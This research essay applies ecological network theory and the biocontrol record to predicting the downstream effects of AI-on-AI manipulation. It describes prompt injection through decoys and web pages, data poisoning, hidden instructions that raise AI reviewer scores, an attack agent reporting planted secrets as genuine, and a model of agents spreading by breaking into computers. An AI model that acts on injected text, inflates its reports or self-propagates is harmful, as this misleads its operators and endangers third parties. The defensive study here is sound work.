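# Predicting second-order effects when one AI system is deployed to manipulate another

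## What it means for one AI system to manipulate another, and which effects are second-order

People use AI systems and AI-generated content to change how other AI systems behave. Artists alter images so that a model learning from them learns the wrong thing. Criminals hide instructions in web pages that other people's AI assistants will read, and companies leave false documents on their networks for AI-driven intruders to find. Each of these people wants a particular change in a particular system. That change has further consequences because other systems and people rely on the altered system, compete with it or learn from its output. Predicting those consequences is a research problem in its own right, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to "downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction".

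### A decoy and what follows from it

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy that protects web applications from AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. The agents here run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Before any attack, one LLM reads the application's source code and picks up to ten places an intruder is likely to attack. A second LLM then writes lures: fake pages, hints that lead to them, and false passwords whose later use reveals the intruder. While the application runs, a router made of fixed code, with no AI, monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a false password or sends attack code to one of the predicted places, the router permanently redirects them to a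 copy of the application on a separate network, where the attack may well succeed but reaches nothing of value.

The decoy is the manipulating system, meaning the AI system, or the content it produces or plants, that somebody uses to change another AI system's behaviour. The intruder is the target system, whose behaviour the manipulation is meant to change. The intended effect is that the real application stays unharmed, and in the tests it mostly did.

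A bystander is any system, person or institution that the manipulation was not aimed at. Here the obvious bystander is a customer whom the router mistakes for an attacker. The router would send that customer to the fake application and never move them back. This is an off-target effect, meaning a direct effect on a bystander or on a behaviour of the target that the manipulation was not aimed at. Roh and colleagues checked for it with a harmless program that follows links, and the router never confirmed that program as an attacker in 117 runs. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything, so the result is weak evidence about real customers.

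A second-order effect arises from the target's changed behaviour, or from how others respond to it. One of the two intruders in the tests was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that appeared in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using within weeks. In 30 of 110 valid runs against a decoy, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those 30 it had not managed a working attack on anything. If its operator then sells the false secret, tries it elsewhere or stops trusting ARTEX, that is a second-order effect. The experiment ended with the report, so nobody knows which response is likely. ARTEX also keeps a database from one task to the next, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools brought up records of other tasks, so a false entry from one defender's decoy could turn up in an attack on somebody else.

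The two kinds of effect differ in whether they would still occur if the target had carried on exactly as before. The misjudged customer would still be stuck in the fake application, so that harm is off-target. The operator would have no false secret to act on, so whatever follows from the secret is second-order. The distinction depends on causes, not intentions, so a second-order effect may be harmful or welcome, and some manipulators aim only for second-order effects.

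### The means, and who uses them

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Artists use it to make unlicensed copying expensive. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes to an image that people hardly notice, but a model trained on enough of these images learns to confuse one kind of object with another.

An adversarial input is content built to make an already trained model err or act against its operator's wishes. The usual form with language models is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) calls this indirect injection, because the attacker plants the text in a web page or database. In direct injection, the attacker types it into the chatbot. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues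 expect companies to seek covert product endorsements, criminals to extract private data and states to spread misinformation. They also cite a demonstration that researchers can raise an AI reviewer's marks by hiding instructions in a manuscript, a tactic some might regard as self-defence.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes decoys, or honeypots, as a way to draw an attacker's effort towards a false target instead of blocking the attack. It uses them against people who copy a commercial AI model by querying it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers website owners a mild version, in which unwelcome crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) waste time in a maze of machine-written pages.

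The 2024 paper on hacking back introduced Mantis, a network defense made up of fake services. Once an AI intruder has broken in, the services insert instructions into their replies that either keep it doing endless useless work or lead it to open its operator's computer to the defender. *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a 2026 research page from the security company Tracebit, gives the aims of this kind of defense as wasting the intruder's work, steering it away from real targets and getting it to reveal its intentions. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reported a drop in attack success of up to 91% in tests. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reported research by two security firms in which AI models often fell for decoys.

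The remaining means of manipulation is messages between AI agents. Anyone who controls one participant in an exchange can send the others false facts, or instructions to pass on. These messages could reach many agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports 2.6 million registrations on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, in its first weeks. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) is a position paper with no experiment. It argues that an adversary could defeat a team of military drones without disabling any of them, by distorting their observations and the messages they exchange when they replan or hand over tasks. Each drone would still work correctly given the information it had, but the drones would fail to work as a team.

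### Two ways of sorting the problem

Franklin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, sort manipulative content by the part of an AI agent's work that it attacks.

| Class of trap | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that a human visitor never sees |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded or authoritative wording that tilts a summary |
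| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a store that the AI agent consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that leads an assistant to disclose private data |
| Systemic | Many AI agents at once | A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of selling |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Output that wears down a reviewer's attention |

There is less evidence for the classes towards the bottom of the table. The DeepMind paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as largely theoretical for now, although The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, quoted Franklin as saying that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

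The systemic class matters most for second-order effects because the attacker wants a chain reaction. It has five members. A congestion trap sends many similar AI agents after the same scarce resource. An interdependence cascade sets off a series of reactions, each triggered by the one before. Tacit collusion uses a public signal to coordinate competing systems, for instance on prices. In a compositional fragment trap, the attacker scatters harmless-looking pieces that become harmful when cooperating AI agents combine them. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many participants to sway a group.

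Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, start from the group instead of the attack. They distinguish three failures. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems with the same goal, conflict is such a failure among systems with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where nobody wants it, as between sellers in a market. Seven risk factors can bring these about:

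- information asymmetries, where some participants know things that others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in members or connections alters the whole group;
- selection pressures, which favour some behaviours over others as people train, keep and discard systems;
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another fall into loops or become unpredictable;
- problems of commitment and trust;
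- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the collective has;
- multi-agent security, the new openings for attack that a group provides.

They say that the list is incomplete and that its entries overlap. They also criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation, because a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm in a network. This criticism is directly relevant to predicting second-order effects.

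### Four routes to a second-order effect

These two schemes and the decoy case suggest four routes to second-order effects: spread to other systems, adaptation by the target or its operator, advantage to the target's rivals, and feedback on the manipulating system.

Spread happens when the target passes on what it has taken in. AI agents give one another facts, instructions and goals, and Hammond and colleagues describe how errors, including planted ones, travel with them. In one simulation they cite, a single doctored image reached as many as a million AI agents. A shared weakness can look like spread to an observer. If one planted text fools a thousand assistants because they all run on the same model, the extra victims are off-target effects, since nothing has passed between the assistants.

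Early decoys relied on injected instructions, but developers now train models to resist these, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth*. Their own decoys instead require the intruder to write a plausible document to get what it wants, and the writing reveals which model the intruder runs on. Attackers adapt as well. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that an AI attacker primed to expect deception identified 97% of decoys, against 19% without the priming. Recognising decoys does not always change behaviour, though. In five of the runs that Roh and colleagues recorded, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy and reported another planted secret as genuine in the same document. Adapting can also make manipulation less effective. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of spoofing, or misleading a market with false signals, in which the spoofer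 kept evading better and better detectors but moved prices less as a result.

A target's rivals gain when the manipulation hurts them less than it hurts the target. The decoy tests contain a hint of this. The other intruder, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two intruders differed in model, software and instructions, and the experimenters captured their findings in different ways, so it is unclear why the results differed. But a criminal whose tool keeps returning worthless secrets has a reason to change tools. Decoys that spoil the work of weak attackers could therefore lead criminals to use stronger ones, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

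Feedback occurs when the consequences of manipulation affect whoever started it. A decoy is a working computer system, and Rouxii's designers built it to exploit decoys after detecting them. Feedback can also be slow. AI developers may train new models on text that older models wrote, so a company that fills the web with false pages to mislead other people's systems may later find those pages in its own training data.

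### Why biological control is a useful comparison

Ecologists have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. In classical biological control, they deliberately release a foreign species so that it will establish itself permanently and suppress a pest. The pest has typically come from abroad and left behind the insects or diseases that kept its numbers down at home. Biologists look for one of those enemies, test which other species it attacks, and release it. The ecological literature calls the released species an "agent", but we call it a "control organism" to avoid confusion with AI agents. Its host range is the set of species it can attack. After release, nobody controls how it feeds, breeds or moves, and the species around it respond. Because it stays, it exerts a press perturbation, a sustained push on one member of a network rather than a single shock.

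Deploying a decoy or a poisoned image resembles biological control, in that somebody deliberately releases something that acts by itself into a network nobody fully understands. The idea of host range, meaning which species an agent can attack, also applies fairly well. Mantis has a narrow range because it injects text only after a visitor has broken into a fake service, while a poisoned image on a public website can affect any model that trains on it. People have also used biological control long enough to see indirect effects develop, and the record includes both lasting successes and serious harm.

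The likeness is weaker on speed and permanence. Most planted text does not copy itself, and its owner can usually take it down, but cannot remove it from a model that has already learned from it. AI systems also change much faster than species, so the set of models that a given lure works on may change with the next release, whereas a host range measured in quarantine may hold for decades. Hammond and colleagues note that artificial agents escape the limits that natural selection places on the pace of adaptation, and add that researchers may therefore be able to test ideas about selection sooner than biologists can.

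### What counts as a successful prediction

People who say that an effect was foreseeable can mean very different things. Four standards, in order of difficulty, keep them apart.

1. Naming the route. The forecaster says how an effect will come about, for example that attackers will learn to recognise decoys. With only four routes on the list, someone who names them all can hardly be wrong, so a useful forecast also says who will be affected and through which step.
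2. Giving the direction. The forecaster says whether something will rise or fall. ARTEX's database shows that this is a real further step. Roh and colleagues identified it as a way for one task to influence another, but could not establish whether old records help the attacker or mislead it.
3. Giving the size. This takes a quantity, a period and a margin of error. That priming would help an attacker spot decoys is easy to guess. That it would raise the share from 19% to 97%, and not to 40%, is a far stronger claim, and it matters far more to a defender deciding what to build.
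4. Giving a calibrated probability. The forecaster attaches a probability to an effect of a stated direction and size, and such probabilities match the facts over many cases: of all the effects given a probability *p*, a fraction *p* occur. Effects rated at 70% should happen about seven times in ten. One case can never show this. Nor is calibration enough by itself, because a forecaster who always quotes the historical average may be well calibrated and still fail to tell a dangerous release from a safe one.

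All four require a forecast made before the outcome and a comparison with what would have happened without the release. The comparison is often the harder part with AI. Franklin and colleagues warn that a trap's effects may appear long after the AI agent encountered it, and that it is difficult to trace a faulty output back to the trap that caused it. A forecaster who predicted no second-order effects may therefore seem right only because nobody could connect the damage to its source.

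## What theory says about predicting indirect effects in a network

To predict a second-order effect, a forecaster has to work out how a change in the target affects the systems around it. Ecologists developed mathematics for this problem because fishing, pollution and released species all put lasting pressure on single members of a food web. Under certain assumptions, the same equations describe any network whose members raise or lower one another's activity, including AI systems that compete for users or supply each other with data.

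### Adding up the paths

The community matrix, *A*, is a table of the direct interactions in a network that has settled, meaning that the level of each member has stopped changing. A species' level is its abundance, and an AI system's level could be the number of people who use it. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of a small increase in member *j*'s level on the growth rate of member *i*. The diagonal entries are the members' effects on themselves, as when a crowded species runs short of food.

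A press perturbation is a constant push *h* on one or more members of the network. The members' levels shift until their interactions cancel the push. If *x* is the list of shifts, then *Ax* + *h* = 0, so *x* = −*A*⁻¹*h*. The matrix *A* contains the direct interactions, and −*A*⁻¹ gives the long-run effects of a push. Koslicki and Novak (2017) point out in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* that this is a first-order approximation, which fails if the push tips the network into a different kind of behaviour.

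Suppose three shopping assistants compete for users. T is the target, B is a bystander, and C is the third assistant. Somebody poisons the product data that T depends on, and T loses users. T takes users from B with strength *c* and from C with strength *d*, while C takes users from B with strength *e*. Each assistant limits itself with strength 1. Neither B nor C affects T, which keeps the calculation short.

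| Effect on | of more T | of more B | of more C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −*c* | −1 | −*e* |
| C | −*d* | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the push lowers T by 1. C faces less competition and rises by *d*. B gains *c* directly from T's decline but loses *de* because C has grown, so B changes by *c* − *de* overall. With *c* = 0.3 and *d* = *e* = 0.5, B rises by 0.05. With *d* = *e* = 0.6, B falls by 0.06. If the true values of *d* and *e* are 0.6, a forecaster who underestimates each by 0.1 will predict a gain for B instead of a loss.

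Larger networks work the same way, with more terms. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, measure every interaction relative to self-limitation and collect the results in a matrix, here called *M*, with zeros on the diagonal. When each self-limitation is 1, as in the example,

−*A*⁻¹ = *I* + *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + …

where *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the push itself. *M* contains the direct effects, *M*² the effects through one intermediary, and so on. Each path contributes the product of its strengths. For the shopping assistants, *M* contributes −*c* and *M*² contributes +*de*. The signs then reverse because the push on T is downward. Real indirect paths can be just as short: gall flies that people released in North America against a weed became food for mice.

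A single long path tends to have a weak effect, since it multiplies many small numbers, but the number of paths grows with their length. Whether the long paths matter depends on the spectral radius of *M*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which Zelnik and colleagues call collectivity and write as φ. If φ is below 1, the effects of long paths shrink toward zero, and a forecaster can ignore paths longer than a few steps. If φ is 1 or more, the sum over paths does not converge, even though −*A*⁻¹ may exist and the network may be stable. Nobody can then divide the outcome into contributions from particular paths, so even naming the route, the easiest of the four standards of prediction, becomes difficult.

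For a network with no particular structure, φ is about √(*p*(*S* − 1)*s*²), where *S* is the number of members, *p* the share of possible links that exist and *s*² the average squared strength of those links. For fifty systems with a tenth of the possible links, φ is about 0.66 at a typical link strength of 0.3 and about 1.1 at 0.5. In simulations, Zelnik and colleagues estimated φ well from a sample of the links when the network had no clear structure. Hierarchies, where influence runs mostly one way, have a much lower φ. In the shopping example, φ is zero because nothing feeds back.

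### How much error a forecast can stand

In *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through perturbation experiments* (1988), the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that long-term outcomes are highly indeterminate when researchers know the direct interactions only to within an order of magnitude. They could not tell which interactions had the largest effects or, for many species, whether the population would increase or decrease.

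The shopping example shows how this happens. Suppose the best estimates are *c* = 0.3 and *d* = *e* = 0.5, so the forecast is that B gains. If *c* is exact and the true values of *d* and *e* could each be anywhere up to 20% above or below their estimates, the forecast is wrong about 13% of the time. If all three strengths could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, uniformly distributed on a log scale, it is wrong about 40% of the time. At a factor of ten, it is wrong 47% of the time, which is little better than chance.

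That example has only three links, and prediction gets harder as a network grows. *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) tested how quickly this happens, using simulated networks and networks based on field data. Once a network had about 25 pairwise interactions, its responses were too indeterminate to predict unless the strengths of those interactions were estimated very well. That is a small network by internet standards, since ten systems form 45 pairs. But even poor estimates gave better predictions on average than knowing only which interactions were helpful and which were harmful, so rough measurement is still worth doing.

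The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Koslicki and Novak compared two food webs of four species. In a simple chain, where each species eats only the one below it, errors in the strengths of the links cannot reverse the direction of any long-run effect, as long as each link keeps its sign. When the top species also ate the one two steps down, changing a single entry of the matrix from 0.045 to 0.005 reversed two of the sixteen long-run effects, including the response of the bottom species to a push on itself. The sizes of the effects, however, were more sensitive in the chain, so a forecaster can be certain of the direction of a change and still have little idea how large it will be.

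All of these calculations assume that the forecaster has included the right links in the network. For *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* (2008), Doak, Estes and colleagues surveyed established field ecologists and found that most had encountered at least one large, unexpected change in abundance caused by a process nobody had suspected. Measuring the known links more precisely would not have helped them predict these changes.

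### Networks that are easier to predict

The early results may be too pessimistic, because they come from networks with fairly arbitrary interaction strengths. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, built 5,000 model food webs that started with 10 to 60 species. They derived the strengths from body size, which governs metabolism and feeding in real animals. They then added errors of up to a factor of ten to these strengths and counted how many long-run effects kept the right direction. Larger webs were still harder to predict, but among webs of the same size, those with more links were easier to predict, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

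This is because body-size rules produce a few strong interactions and many weak ones, and this skew grows as the web becomes more complex. An indirect path is strong only if every link on it is strong, so most indirect paths in a skewed web have little effect. Direct effects then determine the outcome more often, and accurately measuring just the strongest 5% of interactions improved the predictions considerably. In the 2011 study, by contrast, knowing the strongest half perfectly had made little difference while the rest remained uncertain.

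Predictions for large webs with few links were still only slightly better than a coin toss. Large webs do tend to have few links in field data, although ecologists may be missing the weak ones. AI systems also have no metabolism, so the rule that produced the skew does not apply to them. They might have a skew for other reasons, for example if a few model providers serve most applications, but someone would have to measure this.

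In *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) studied which species to measure when only some can be measured precisely. They began with model food webs of 50 species and errors of about 10% in every parameter, then reduced the errors to 2% for one species at a time. After each step they used the current, imperfect model to choose the next species, preferring those that strongly affect others and respond strongly themselves. Measuring 20% of the species in this order gave predictions about as good as measuring 60% to 80% in random order. The most valuable species to measure were long-lived top predators with a varied diet. The nearest equivalent among AI systems might be a long-running assistant that draws on many sources, but this analogy is a guess.

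They also tried the method on a real case, the arrival of the predatory peacock bass in Panama's Gatun Lake. Using crude estimates based on general scaling rules, the model correctly predicted the direction of change for 9 of 12 groups of species. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ecologists had published the outcome forty years earlier and some of the correct answers were declines in fish that the bass eats. The model's errors are more informative about second-order effects. For instance, it predicted that black terns would gain from the decline of rival predators, but the terns declined too.

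In some networks, the signs of the links are enough to predict whether indirect effects help or harm, without any measurement of link strengths. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) describes one such class. The members must fall into two camps, with only helpful links inside each camp and only harmful links between them. If each member also limits itself and the network is stable, a push that favours one member can never harm that member's camp or help the other.

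The three shopping assistants fail this test. T harms C, so those two belong in different camps, but both harm B, so B fits in neither camp. If C instead helped B, say by sharing its product data, B and C would form one camp and T the other. B would then gain *c* + *de* from the decline of T, however strong each effect is. Food webs usually fail the test because a predator gains from its prey while the prey loses. Many relationships in AI have the same form. For example, a chatbot gains from the websites it reads, while the websites lose visitors who now ask the chatbot.

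For networks outside this class, Giordano and Altafini offer a test that needs only a range for each link's strength. The forecaster calculates the effect at every combination of the highest and lowest values. If the sign is always the same, it also holds for all values in between. With *c* = 0.3 and with *d* and *e* between 0.4 and 0.6, the effect on B ranges from −0.06 to +0.14, so its direction is uncertain. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain link. A computer can easily do the roughly 34 million calculations for 25 uncertain links, but 100 links require more than 10³⁰, so in practice the test suits small networks.

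*Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs*, a 2017 modelling study, found that responses were easier to predict when the food web was spread over linked habitats. The study considered only disturbances to one habitat at a time. A manipulation aimed at one company's AI agents may be similarly local, unlike poisoning a model that thousands of companies use.

### Why early results mislead

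The formula −*A*⁻¹*h* gives the network's position after it has settled. Before then, direct effects appear first, because an indirect effect begins only once the intermediary has changed.

In the version of the example where B ends up losing, *d* = *e* = 0.6. One unit of time is how long an assistant on its own takes to recover about 63% of the way from a disturbance. After the push on T begins, B gains users, and its gain peaks at +0.065 at 1.7 units. The growth of C then reverses the gain. B is back where it started at about 3.9 units and settles at −0.06. Someone who ran a trial for two units would report a benefit about as large as the eventual harm.

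Yodzis warned in 1988 that short-term observations are useless for estimating long-term effects. Zelnik and colleagues found that this depends on φ. They simulated 5,000 communities, disturbed each one, extrapolated the early trend and compared it with the final state. The extrapolation matched the final state well at low φ and steadily less well as φ rose. A forecaster who knows that φ is low therefore has some reason to trust a short trial.

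Some networks may be disturbed too often to settle into a final state. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* (2023) argues that when disturbances are frequent, the immediate response to a disturbance can predict extinction better than the stability of the final state. AI developers replace their models often, so a decoy's first effects may be the only ones that occur before the target changes.

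### Contagion and its threshold

The community matrix describes members whose levels rise and fall. When the thing that spreads is a planted instruction or a false fact, what matters is how many AI agents carry it. The simplest model of contagion follows the infected share, *i*:

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*) − γ*i*

The first term is the rate of new infections. Each carrier passes the text on successfully at rate β, but only contacts with uninfected agents, a share 1 − *i*, produce new infections. The second term is recovery at rate γ, for instance when an operator clears an AI agent's memory. If β is greater than γ, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β; otherwise the infection dies out. With γ = 0.2, two thirds of the agents end up infected at β = 0.6, and none do at β = 0.18.

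The table gives the effect of a 10% error in β, with γ held at 0.2.

| Estimated β | Predicted final share | If true β is 10% lower | If true β is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 67% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.21 | 5% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Far above the threshold, a 10% error in β hardly changes the final share. Just above it, the same error means the outcome could be anything from no lasting infection to nearly three times the predicted share. This is because the final share changes with β at a rate of γ/β², which is about 0.6 at β = 0.6 and about 4.5 at β = 0.21. In the bottom row, a 10% increase brings β to 0.198, so a slightly larger error would cross the threshold.

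Early data are also less informative near the threshold. If the rates are per day, infections at β = 0.6 double every 1.7 days at first, so a defender can learn a lot from a week of observation. At β = 0.21 they double every 69 days, and random variation can hide the trend for months. An infection that starts with a single agent may also die out by chance before taking hold, with probability γ/β. That probability is one in three at β = 0.6 and 95% at β = 0.21, so in the latter case several failed outbreaks would not prove that the next one will fail.

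The equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Real networks have hubs, and a few very active agents can keep an infection going even when the average agent would not. Researchers have begun to measure how messages spread between AI agents, and such measurements are the only way to tell whether a particular group is above or below the threshold.

### A threshold that depends on numbers

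In the contagion model, the threshold depends on rates, and starting with more infected agents does not change where the infection settles. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a population in which the starting number decides the outcome. Its AI agents add members to their group by breaking into computers or by recruiting AI systems that are already running. Recruiting a running system is a form of manipulation, and each recruit can help with the next attempt.

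During each round, the group loses a fraction μ of its members, because defenders detect them or their computing budget runs out. If the round's attempt to expand succeeds, the group gains κ new members for each existing one. When agents work alone, a group of any size grows only if each agent's chance of success is above μ/κ. When they work together, the chance of success *p*(*N*) rises with the number of agents *N*, and the population follows

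τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

where τ is the length of a round. A small group shrinks because it fails too often. A large group of exactly the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who studied how animals benefit from living in groups.

Crawley and Tanaka find the threshold by treating each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which the agents divide among themselves. In their formula, doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−*g*), where *g* measures the benefit of collaboration. In their example, a group needs a 20% success rate to grow, and a laboratory that tests 16 agents sees a rate of 10%. With *g* = 0.035, a group of more than about 463 agents would grow, even though the test looks reassuring.

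This threshold is very sensitive to *g*. It is about 300 agents at *g* = 0.04 and about 800 at *g* = 0.03. Measuring *g* that precisely would take many runs, because doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. By the usual statistical standards, a laboratory would need more than 3,000 runs at each size to detect that difference reliably. The same sensitivity can also help a defender. If decoys raised the loss rate by a quarter, the threshold would rise from 463 agents to about 2,900.

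Crawley and Tanaka do not say that any current population is near such a threshold, and they present the model as a framework rather than a source of precise predictions. Several of its assumptions favour growth. It assumes that new computers and credentials never run out, and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. It also assumes that agents explore mostly different options, which may be optimistic for copies of one AI model that tend to produce the same ideas. The reason to take the model seriously is a gap in testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

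### When the members learn

The calculations so far assume that the strengths stay the same after the push, but they may change if the members learn. Suppose a forecaster measures *c* = 0.3 and *d* = *e* = 0.5 exactly and correctly calculates that B would gain 0.05. After T weakens, the company behind C notices that users are looking for alternatives and starts advertising to B's customers, which raises *e* to 0.7. B now loses 0.05. The forecaster could not have measured the new value of *e* before the release because it did not exist yet.

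Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a model fitted to past behaviour may fail once a new policy gives people reason to behave differently. Ecologists face a slower version because evolution can change both the parameters of an ecological model and the form of its equations, as Godfray and May (2014) note in *Open questions*. AI behaviour can change abruptly, as in the Rouxii experiments, where the attacker became far better at recognising decoys as soon as its instructions led it to expect deception.

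Learning can also prevent a network from settling at all. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studied two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors and gradually favour the moves that have paid off. In some versions where one player's gain is the other's loss, their strategies wandered chaotically instead of settling into random choice, as one might expect. Two almost identical starting points then led to completely different histories.

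*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with randomly generated payoffs and many possible moves. Whether the players settled on stable strategies depended on how quickly they forgot old results and how sharply they reacted to recent ones. As the number of players grew, the range of conditions under which they settled shrank towards nothing. Chaos and other unsettled behaviour may therefore be normal in complicated games with many learners. However, real markets are not random games, and AI developers do not follow the simple learning rule in these models, so the result is a reason to check for chaos but not evidence that any particular group of AI systems is chaotic.

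Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If an error doubles every week, a forecaster who makes the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate gains only about ten more weeks. Averages may still be predictable, just as climate is more predictable than weather. A forecaster could then give a well-calibrated probability that a bystander will lose users over a year without being able to predict what will happen in March.

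### Which assumptions AI systems meet

AI systems differ so much that no assumption holds or fails for all of them. The table gives a judgement of where each assumption is most and least reasonable.

| Assumption | More reasonable for | Less reasonable for |
|---|---|---|
| The push is small | One decoy on one company's network | Poisoned data in a widely used model |
| The network had settled before the push | Established services with steady use | Markets where new models keep appearing |
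| Strengths stay fixed | A model between updates, with no memory of past tasks | AI agents with lasting memory, or operators who change tools |
| The forecaster knows all the links | AI agents inside one company's system | AI agents that read the open web |
| Members mix at random | Large groups that assign partners by chance | Networks with hubs or fixed partners |
| Members succeed and fail independently | Systems built on different models | Many copies of the same model |

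The last row matters for contagion as well as population growth. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so the average β across many models may poorly predict the spread in a group that all run on the same model. The spread could be far above the threshold in one company and far below it in another.

The assumption that strengths stay fixed is probably the most doubtful, since manipulation is meant to change behaviour and the people who run the target have good reason to respond. How much this matters depends on timing. If an AI company updates its model twice a year, a forecaster can treat the model itself as fixed for months, but its users and operators can react within hours.

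AI researchers have one large advantage over ecologists, which is that they can copy a group of agents, apply the push to one copy and leave another alone. Comparing the two copies measures the effect of T on B directly, without estimating every link in between, and enough repetitions would give a probability even if single runs were chaotic. But researchers can copy only the systems they have access to, and many second-order effects pass through customers, competitors and criminals who are not in the copy.

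## The record of species released to control pests

Ecologists cannot test a release on a copy of an ecosystem, but they can study past releases. People have released foreign species to control weeds and insect pests for about 150 years. Several reviews compare what scientists expected those species to attack with what they actually attacked.

### 512 species released against weeds

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, measured the harm that biological weed control has done to other plants. They added 147 control organisms to a catalogue of 365 released during the twentieth century, for a total of 512 up to May 2012. They then searched the literature for reports of these species attacking plants other than the target weed, and graded each report on a five-step scale adapted from the one New Zealand uses to assess new organisms.

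| Grade | Effect on the non-target plant |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding, on which few of the control organism's young develop |
| Minor | Seasonal damage to fewer than half the plants, which recover |
| Moderate | The control organism lives on the plant permanently and reduces the population's reproduction |
| Major | Plants die, and the effect on the population is easy to detect |
| Massive | The population declines rapidly, and the species may disappear |

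Only the last three grades counted as significant, because only there does the plant population suffer and not just individual plants.

Of 193 reported cases of effects on non-target plants, 140 contained enough detail to grade, and all but 11 of those were minimal or minor. The graded cases involved 116 kinds of plant and 43 control organisms. The worst effect was minimal for 33 of these organisms, minor for six, and more serious for four, which were the cactus moth and three weevils that feed on thistles. These four make up 0.8% of the 512 control organisms in the record, and 469 of the 512 had no recorded effect on any non-target plant.

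The serious harm fell on close relatives of the target. Suckling and Sforza describe all the seriously affected plants as members of the target's own genus, but their examples include a target thistle in the genus *Carduus* and harmed thistles in the related genus *Cirsium*. No attack outside the target's plant family was graded above minor.

The 0.8% also includes species that died out after release and so had no chance to do harm. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed control organisms never established themselves. If the same share failed everywhere, about 328 of the 512 would have survived, and the four harmful ones would be 1.2% of the survivors.

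A low rate of harm does not show that anyone forecast well. Someone who called all 512 species safe without testing any would have been right 508 times. Good forecasting depends on whether a test could have identified the other four. Suckling and Sforza think it could, since they judge the serious harms predictable by modern standards. In the 1960s, researchers tested the thistle seed weevil on only one native North American thistle because their aim was to protect crops.

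Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, examined 132 cases of attack on non-target plants and judged 70 of them predictable from information available before release. But in 21 of those 70, the attack was more extensive than the information had suggested, and 19 of the 21 involved the same three thistle weevils. People could have foreseen that the weevils would attack native thistles, but not how much. The worst cases in the record therefore meet the standards for predicting the route and direction of an effect, but not its size.

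### How host-range tests work

Researchers first find out which plants an insect uses in its home region. They then list test plants for the place of release, starting with the target weed's closest relatives and moving to more distant ones. The reasoning is that specialised insects recognise their hosts by traits that related plants tend to share.

Researchers expose the insect to each plant on the list in quarantine. In a no-choice test, it gets one kind of plant and must eat that or starve. In a choice test, it gets several kinds at once. They record whether the insect feeds and lays eggs, and whether the young grow into adults. They may also check whether females can mature eggs on the plant, which helps distinguish a plant the insect might damage in passing from one it could live on permanently.

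The conditions are deliberately harsh. Devos, Craig and colleagues (2019), in *Using problem formulation for fit-for-purpose pre-market environmental risk assessments*, explain that risk assessors generally prefer to start with a worst case. They can stop if no harm appears even then, and otherwise they move on to more realistic trials outdoors.

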